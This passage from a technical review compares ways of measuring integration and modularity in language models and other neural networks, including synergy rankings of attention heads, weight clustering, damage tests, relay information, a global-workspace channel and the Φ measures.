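Synergy can also persist over time. For example, two units might take random values but alternate between matching and differing. Whether they match now determines whether they match next, but neither unit's value alone helps predict this. The researchers used this persistent synergy and the corresponding persistent redundancy as their two measures, following earlier work on the human brain.

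They gave the models about 60 prompts, with tasks from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, and recorded 100 tokens of each response. At every token they measured the size of each attention head's output, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head on each prompt. For DeepSeek V2 Lite they measured the outputs of experts instead of heads.

The researchers then calculated persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged them over the prompts. Each head's synergy and redundancy scores were the averages over all the pairs it belonged to. The researchers ranked the heads on each score, then subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

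In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, this combined rank was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late ones. The researchers call the middle region a "synergistic core". They also examined copies of Pythia-1B saved throughout its training. The pattern was missing at the start of training, when the model already had the same architecture, so it must depend on what the model learned.

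However, ranks are only relative. Some heads will rank highest even if every pair has very little synergy, and doubling the synergy of every pair would leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking can show where synergy is highest within a model, but not whether one model is more integrated than another or whether a model became more integrated during training.

### One model, two graphs

The researchers also built two graphs for each model, with heads (or experts) as the nodes. They weighted the link between each pair by its synergy in one graph and by its redundancy in the other. In every model they examined, the synergy graph had greater global efficiency and the redundancy graph had greater modularity.

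The same recordings can therefore make a model look integrated or modular, depending on the kind of information in the graph. A module in the redundancy graph is a group of heads whose activity carries much the same information. Those heads may do the same job or just respond to the same feature of the text. This modularity is statistical, so it doesn't show whether damage to one group would spare the abilities that depend on another.

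### Damaging and training selected heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, to test whether the highly ranked ones matter more. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's on the same text. In all four models tested, this order moved the probabilities further than a random order did.

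They also added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy the most, noise in random heads reduced it less, and noise in the most redundant heads had the smallest effect. They plot the results of both experiments but don't summarise them as effect sizes.

They do give effect sizes for fine-tuning, in which they trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads:

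| Training method | Synergistic half compared with a random half | Synergistic half compared with the redundant half |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Higher accuracy, Hedges' g ≈ 1.4 | Higher accuracy, Hedges' g ≈ 5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among runs. A value of 5.0 is very large, but it could come from a modest gain in accuracy if the runs were nearly identical. The advantage over random heads (g = 1.4) is much less certain, because with five runs per group its 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 2.8. A random half also shares about half its heads with the synergistic half, which should narrow the gap between them.

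Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked answers. The researchers suggest that the choice of which heads to train made no difference under this method because it encourages memorisation, which can use any part of a network. That is possible, but the two methods also used different training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. The comparison also involved only one model.

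A head's layer may also explain part of the results. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so each experiment in effect also compared middle layers with outer ones. Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked heads from the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of layer. Ranking heads by a simpler statistic, such as their average correlation with other heads, would show whether that statistic predicts the damage equally well.

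### How unconnected heads can appear synergistic

A more serious problem with the score is that persistent synergy can be high for two heads that never interact. The score depends on the rule for redundancy. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used minimum mutual information, but the formula printed in the study takes the minimum separately for each outcome. With either rule, the score has the same flaw as integrated synergy, which is 1 bit for two unconnected units that each store their own coin flip.

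ΦID can make this error larger. With minimum mutual information, persistent redundancy is the smallest of four amounts: the information that each unit's present value gives about each unit's next value. For the stored coins it is 0, because neither unit predicts the other. Solving the remaining equations gives the following atoms, in bits:

| Form now | Redundant next | Unique to unit 1 next | Unique to unit 2 next | Synergistic next |
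|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | **2** |

The atoms add up to the correct total of 2 bits, but persistent synergy alone is also 2 bits, and negative atoms cancel the excess. In general, the persistent synergy of two unconnected units is twice the information that the less predictable one carries about its own future. Two unconnected Gaussian units that each keep 80% of their previous value score 1.47 bits. The coupled pair with independent noise, from the comparison of practical measures, scores only 0.13 bits.

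The top-ranked heads might therefore be those whose activity is steady from one token to the next but unlike that of other heads. This would fit the damage experiments, because no other head could easily replace them, and the graphs, because strong links between all the steady heads would give short paths and no obvious clusters. If so, the synergistic core would be almost the opposite of an integrated whole, since it would contain some of the most independent heads in the model.

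The published results don't show whether this happened, but the existing recordings could. One way to check is to apply the shuffle described earlier, pairing one head's series with another head's series from a different prompt. If the synergy stays high, it can't come from interaction between the heads.

Another option is to replace persistent synergy with the revised Φ that Mediano and colleagues applied to oscillators, which is whole-minus-sum plus persistent redundancy. Even with the same redundancy rule, this gives 0 bits for the two separate units and 0.43 for the coupled pair. If the middle layers still have the highest values, the case for a synergistic core would be much stronger.

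### Pairs and the whole

Even a corrected score for pairs would not be the Φ of the whole model, because it involves no search for the weakest split. The score could be high for a model with two separate groups of heads, as could causal density averaged over all pairs, even though the whole model's Φ would be zero.

Measuring only pairs can also miss integration. If one of three units takes the XOR of all three units' previous values, and the other two take fresh coin flips, the three together give 1 bit of information about their future, but no pair gives any about its own. Riedl and Rosas (Rosas also co-authored the synergistic-core study) point out that the synergistic-core study measured only pairs of heads, not combinations of three or more. They add that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables.

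*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) looked at groups of three attention heads in early layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Its score compares the total dependence among the three heads with the sum of the dependence within each pair. Three copies of one coin flip have a total dependence of 2 bits and a pairwise sum of 3 bits, so such a score would be −1. Two coin flips and their XOR would score +1.

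Every group of three that the study measured had a negative score. This agrees with the finding that early layers are mostly redundant, but it doesn't test the middle layers. A negative score means only that redundancy outweighs synergy, so there may still be some synergy.

### A partial replication

A different team, Zhang and colleagues, calculated the same two atoms from the size of each head's output while Qwen3-8B-Base solved school mathematics problems. They subtracted the raw scores instead of the ranks, and again found that the heads with the most synergy relative to redundancy were concentrated in the middle layers.

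They then removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT. Accuracy fell most when they started with the synergistic heads, less with random heads and least with the redundant ones. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one set of prompts or one team's analysis. But the replication uses the same atoms and the same single number per head, so it cannot test whether persistent synergy measures interaction.

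The same study also offers evidence that doesn't depend on ΦID. The researchers built short word sequences that followed patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. They trained a classifier to recognise the pattern from a layer's output in one vocabulary and tested it in the other. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the identity of individual words was harder to recover. The middle layers therefore seem to process text differently from the outer ones, but this difference doesn't make each stage of processing a separate module.

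### The missing calculation

Nobody seems to have published a calculation of Φ* or Φ_G on transformer activations, or a use of the spectral approximation to split them. He and colleagues extended the replacement test they had used on small recurrent networks to sets of attention heads in language models. The test can identify a small set of heads that controls an answer, but it doesn't measure integration across a split.

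Φ_G should be feasible to compute with attention heads as the units. For a model with 240 heads, about 60 responses of 100 tokens would be enough to invert the covariance matrix, but chance correlations would add about 7 bits to the estimate of time-delayed mutual information. A million transitions from one token to the next would reduce that error to about 0.04 bits.

Queyranne's algorithm would need about five months to find the weakest split, as measured by Φ_G, at the speeds Kitazono and colleagues reported in 2018. The spectral approximation would need only 2,189 evaluations, but its answer would need checking because it closely matched the true cut in fewer than half of Toker and Sommer's simulated 250-unit networks.

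## Other tests of modularity and what Φ would add to them

A search that takes months is worthwhile only if Φ shows something about a network that faster methods do not. Researchers already look for modules by clustering a network's weights, damaging its units, following information from input to output, and tracing the channels that many circuits share.

### Clustering the weights

An analyst can examine a network's weights without running it. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained image classifiers into graphs, with units as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the links. They divided each graph by spectral clustering, usually into 12 clusters, and scored the result with the normalised cut, here for more than two clusters:

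normalised cut = Σ (weight of links leaving a cluster / weight of all links attached to its units).

The sum runs over the clusters, and a link inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. Dividing the score by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of connection weight that runs between clusters. A low score means the clusters are well separated.

Some clustering can arise by chance, especially when a few weights are much stronger than the rest. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled copy. If a trained network scores lower than all its copies, chance is unlikely to explain how its weights are arranged.

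Fully connected networks usually passed this test, unless they were trained with a penalty on large weights. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers were also reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, gave mixed results.

The effect can be statistically clear but small. In one test, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits, silencing random units during training and removing 90% of the weights. With four clusters, these networks had an average normalised cut of 1.84, about 10 standard deviations below the 2.04 of their shuffled copies. The networks were still heavily interconnected, with 46% of the connection weight leaving its cluster, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Béna and Goodman warn against inferring any functional modularity from moderate structural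 modularity.

The number of clusters also matters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, at least 37 of 40 networks were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies. With two clusters, none was significantly clusterable. This could be a problem for Φ, which analysts usually compute across a bipartition, because a network with several modules may have no single division into two that stands out.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) estimates the number of modules in a network from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its connection weights. A network that processes four inputs separately should have four eigenvalues near 0 and a large gap before the fifth. Modules emerged when the training noise grew with a unit's activity, although a linear network that learned to copy its inputs stayed non-modular.

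Filan and colleagues tried to make networks more modular by adding a penalty to the training objective that favoured separable weights. In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average normalised cut (lower means more modular) from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, accuracy held up, but the penalised networks scored 8.93, which was worse than the 8.14 scored by their randomly shuffled copies. The penalty had made the weights easier to cluster in almost any arrangement.

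*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusters in the weights lowers accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. It instead trains the network so that each input uses only a few modules and different inputs use different ones. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalises long connections in networks trained by reinforcement learning, then looks for modules with distinct functions.

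Weight clustering also ignores biases, the constants added to each unit's input. Suppose two groups of units are connected only through a ReLU unit whose bias is so negative that it never switches on. The weights show a strong link, but no signal passes between the groups. Recording the network's activity would reveal this, so measures based on activity have an advantage in this case.

### Damaging the network

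Damage tests measure function directly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain.

Every problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference between the answers and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those units' activations with values from the problem's other version and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

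| Source of the damaged units | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The overall figure of 25.9% is high partly because 20 of the 46 tasks involve formal reasoning. If the four kinds of task had equal weight, it would be about 19%, still far above the damage to other abilities. The selected units overlapped by 12.9% for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. In GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

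This is strong evidence of functional specialisation, but the selection method can miss units that all the tasks share. A unit's score is the difference between its activations in the two versions, multiplied by its estimated effect on the answer. A unit with the same activation in both versions scores zero, even if the model needs it to produce either answer. A model could therefore have specialised units for each ability and still depend on a large set of shared units.

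The tests also start from a list of abilities, but Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) worked without one in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and recorded which units had the largest estimated effect on each prediction. They then linked units that appeared together more often than chance and clustered the links.

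The researchers tested each group on new prompts in two ways, leaving the attention heads intact. Removing the group should change the prediction, and keeping it while removing the other units in the same layers should preserve the prediction. One group of six units, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing it changed the next-token probabilities substantially, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept those six units and four that matter for many kinds of prompt, and removed the rest of the 86,016 units in those layers, the divergence was only 0.05.

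Groups that passed both tests accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The remaining prompts might involve larger groups, or groups the method failed to find, so they are not evidence that the rest of the model is unified.

The "an" group also shows how damage tests can mislead. Keeping only its strongest unit recovered most of the group's effect. Yet removing any one of the six units, including the strongest, changed almost nothing because the others compensated, so someone who removed units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing the strongest unit and one partner raised the divergence from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing a third unit raised it to 2.20.

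Not every unit has a substitute. In a group that copies names from earlier text, removing one unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A tester can't know in advance which units have substitutes, and checking every combination quickly becomes impossible.

### Following information from input to output

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced relay information partly because such knockouts are often inconclusive. It measures how much information passes from the input to the output through a chosen group of hidden units:

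relay information = I(input; output | other units) − I(input; output | other units and group).

The vertical bar again marks what is already known. If the hidden layer completely determines the output, the second term is zero, and relay information is how much the input still reduces uncertainty about the output once we know the activity of the units outside the group.

The researchers tested the measure on a network with built-in modules. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise one handwritten digit each, then joined them into a network with 20 hidden units. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden units on all ten digits. Both networks used tanh units, and the researchers sorted the units' activations into two levels.

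Twenty units can form about a million groups. Instead of checking them all, Hintze and Adami started with all 20 units and repeatedly removed the one whose loss reduced relay information least, which took 210 evaluations. This took about 30 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for the full search, and fewer than 0.9% of groups matched or beat the ones it found.

In the joined network, relay information correctly identified the pair of units for each digit and explained at least 75% of the variation in how much damage a knockout caused. In the ordinary network, it explained at least 45%, and the information about each digit was spread over many units. Φ has not yet passed a comparable test.

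Redundancy is still a problem for relay information. If two units carry the same bit to the output, each alone has zero relay information because the other already supplies the bit. Only the pair has 1 bit. The search will remove one unit without loss and then treat the other as indispensable. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that redundant groups can mislead the search.

They conclude that the ordinary network has no modular structure "in information space". That may be too strong, because they measured only groups of whole units. Saha and colleagues found modules in tanh networks after a change of coordinates, and a similar result in Swin-Base, an image model. In Swin-Base, they looked for one subspace that represents an image's style and another that represents its content, then searched each for similar images. When each subspace had to consist of whole units, searching the style subspace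 returned images of the same style only 1.1 times as often as searching the content subspace. After a general linear change of coordinates, the ratio was 16.1. This experiment tested image search rather than the effects of damage, but it shows that looking only at single units can miss a lot of structure.

### Modules as groups that exchange little information

Relay information measures the information passing between a network's input and output. Another approach defines modules as groups of units that exchange much more information internally than with each other. The argument for this definition is that a connection's strength doesn't show how much it communicates. For example, a unit may receive a precise number but respond only to whether it is positive. The connection then communicates 1 bit if the number is positive half the time, but only 0.47 bits if it is positive 90% of the time,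 even if the weight is the same.

Ordinary mutual information can't separate this traffic from the effects of shared input, but an intervention can. The analyst sets group B to states drawn from its usual range, regardless of the current input, and observes how group C responds. If b and c are states of the two groups, a possible score is

Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [P(c | do(b)) / P(c)],

where "do(b)" means that the analyst has forced B into state b. To find modules, the analyst would search for the split with the least exchange and compare it with the average over all splits. This is close to the idea behind Φ, but it also applies to feedforward networks.

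The main objection is that activations have no single true probability distribution, because how often each occurs depends on the inputs. Training data are a natural choice of inputs, since training shaped the network to handle them. But the network might divide differently on unusual inputs or random noise, and those divisions are not obviously less real.

One reply is to treat the recorded activations as the whole distribution and count how often each state occurs. This removes the need to estimate an underlying distribution. But large groups of continuous units rarely repeat a state, so the score would again depend on the number of inputs or the choice of bins.

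The formula also fails in a simple case. Let the input be a fair coin flip, let B copy it, and let C be the XOR of the input and B. Without intervention, C is always 0, so P(c = 1) is zero. When the analyst sets B at random, C becomes 1 half the time, and the score is infinite. Taking P(c) from the intervened runs instead gives a score of 0, although B clearly affects C. The analyst gets the correct answer, 1 bit, only by also conditioning on the input, so the definition needs more work before anyone uses it to judge Φ.

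### A channel that many circuits share

A network can also have specialised parts that communicate through a common channel. Global workspace theory, which neuroscientists developed to explain conscious access, describes specialised processors that work separately and a shared workspace that makes selected information available to all of them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, reports a similar channel in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found it by looking for internal states that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. They then combined the average with the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores, which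 gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in a particular sentence. The researchers call the resulting set of states the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation. Each state combines a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. Its contents are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly reflect the next token.

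To test whether the channel has a causal role, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's full representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in only 5%, although it contained about 93% of the variation. This remaining effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

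The channel matters much more for some abilities than for others. If the researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" while the model processes a Spanish passage, it labels the passage as French but continues it in Spanish. Removing the strongest contents of the J-space impairs flexible reasoning but leaves most basic abilities intact. The effect on reasoning is more informative than the effect on verbal reports, since some influence on reports is unsurprising when the method selects directions for their effect on words. The method can miss concepts that take more than one token to express.

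Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neural version of workspace theory, welcomed the result but had four main reservations. They set these out in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

- **Entry:** In brains, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way. The original draft had not shown this in the model. Later analyses found that ambiguous evidence quickly settles into one interpretation, but Dehaene and Naccache still want fuller tests.
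- **Capacity:** About 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Many of the concepts overlap, though, and a later analysis suggests about six coherent ideas in total.
- **Location:** Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain. The J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's activity.
- **Recurrence:** Feedback loops sustain the brain's workspace, while a transformer's single pass has none. Successive layers and the feeding back of tokens may partly make up for this.

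The location of the J-space is a particular problem for Φ because no split between units separates this channel from everything else. A single rotation can't isolate it either, because it consists of many overlapping combinations of directions. Even if an analyst could treat the channel as a separate part, Φ would measure only the weakest split. If seven specialised groups exchanged a lot of information through a channel and an eighth barely used it, Φ would mainly reflect the eighth group's isolation rather than how strongly the channel unites the other seven.

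The study doesn't establish that the model has separate modules around the channel, and Gurnee and colleagues note that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors. Their method detects a shared means of communication, while Han and colleagues' damage tests detect specialised units. A model could have both, so classifying it as either unified or modular may be too simple.

### What each method supplies

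| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clustering | The weights | A score and a grouping | Biases, unused connections, modules that mix units |
| Damage tests | Test tasks or prompts, and control of activations | The abilities or predictions that depend on each group | Redundant groups and untested abilities |
| Relay information | Labelled inputs, outputs and activations | A score for each group and a minimal group | Redundant alternatives and modules that mix units |
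| Information exchange under intervention | Control of activations and a chosen distribution | A score and a split | Effects that depend on both the sender and the input |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients, prompts and control of activations | A shared channel, its contents and its effects | The modules that use the channel, and concepts without a single token |
| Φ_G or Φ* | A long recording and a choice of units and time step | A score and the weakest split | Function, copying within one time step, several modules at once |

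Only damage tests and the Jacobian lens help explain a mechanism, because they show what changes when a researcher alters a particular part. Φ and weight clustering both produce a number and a grouping, so they are the closest alternatives to each other.

### Where Φ could be better

Φ would be most useful for a network whose organisation changes while its weights stay fixed. For example, a recurrent network might have two groups of units, linked by other units that switch on for one kind of input and stay off for another. Weight clustering gives the same result for both kinds of input. Φ_G could be positive in recordings where the linking units are on and zero where they are off, and the weakest split would show where communication had stopped. The analyst could find both without a list of the network's abilities.

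Φ also covers the whole system at once. A damage test may show that two abilities use different units without showing whether those units communicate. A Φ_G of zero across the split between the two groups of units would suggest that they don't, and a researcher could try separating the network there.

### Where simpler methods may be enough

The best case against Φ is that other methods may already supply all of this. The rings of eight units from the earlier simulations provide a direct comparison. The formulas give these values for a split into two arcs of four units:

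| Ring | Normalised cut | Φ* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every link has a weight of 0.9 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| Every link has a weight of 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Six links of 0.9, two links of 0.2 between the halves | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The normalised cut is the same for both uniform rings and much lower for the ring with a boundary, which is how a modularity score should behave. Φ* gives this order only after it is divided by the time-delayed mutual information. The normalised cut can also be computed without recording activity.

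Testing a network whose organisation changes with its input requires a recording of its activity, but may not require Φ. An analyst can use the covariances needed for Φ_G to fit a linear model that predicts each unit's next value from the present values of all units. Φ_G is zero across a split exactly when the model's coefficients that cross the split are zero. Clustering those coefficients, instead of the same-time correlations used by the spectral approximation, should therefore reveal any complete separation that Φ_G could find. Φ_G would add a scale in bits and a way to rank incomplete separations, which might be useful but would contribute much less than discovering the modules.

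Neither score can replace damage tests. Researchers who ranked attention heads by synergy still had to damage the heads to show that the ranking mattered. A fair comparison would calculate Φ_G, the normalised cut and the clustered coefficients for the same trained networks, and check how well each one predicts which abilities survive when a group of units is damaged. Φ_G is worth the extra computation only if it predicts this better than the other two.
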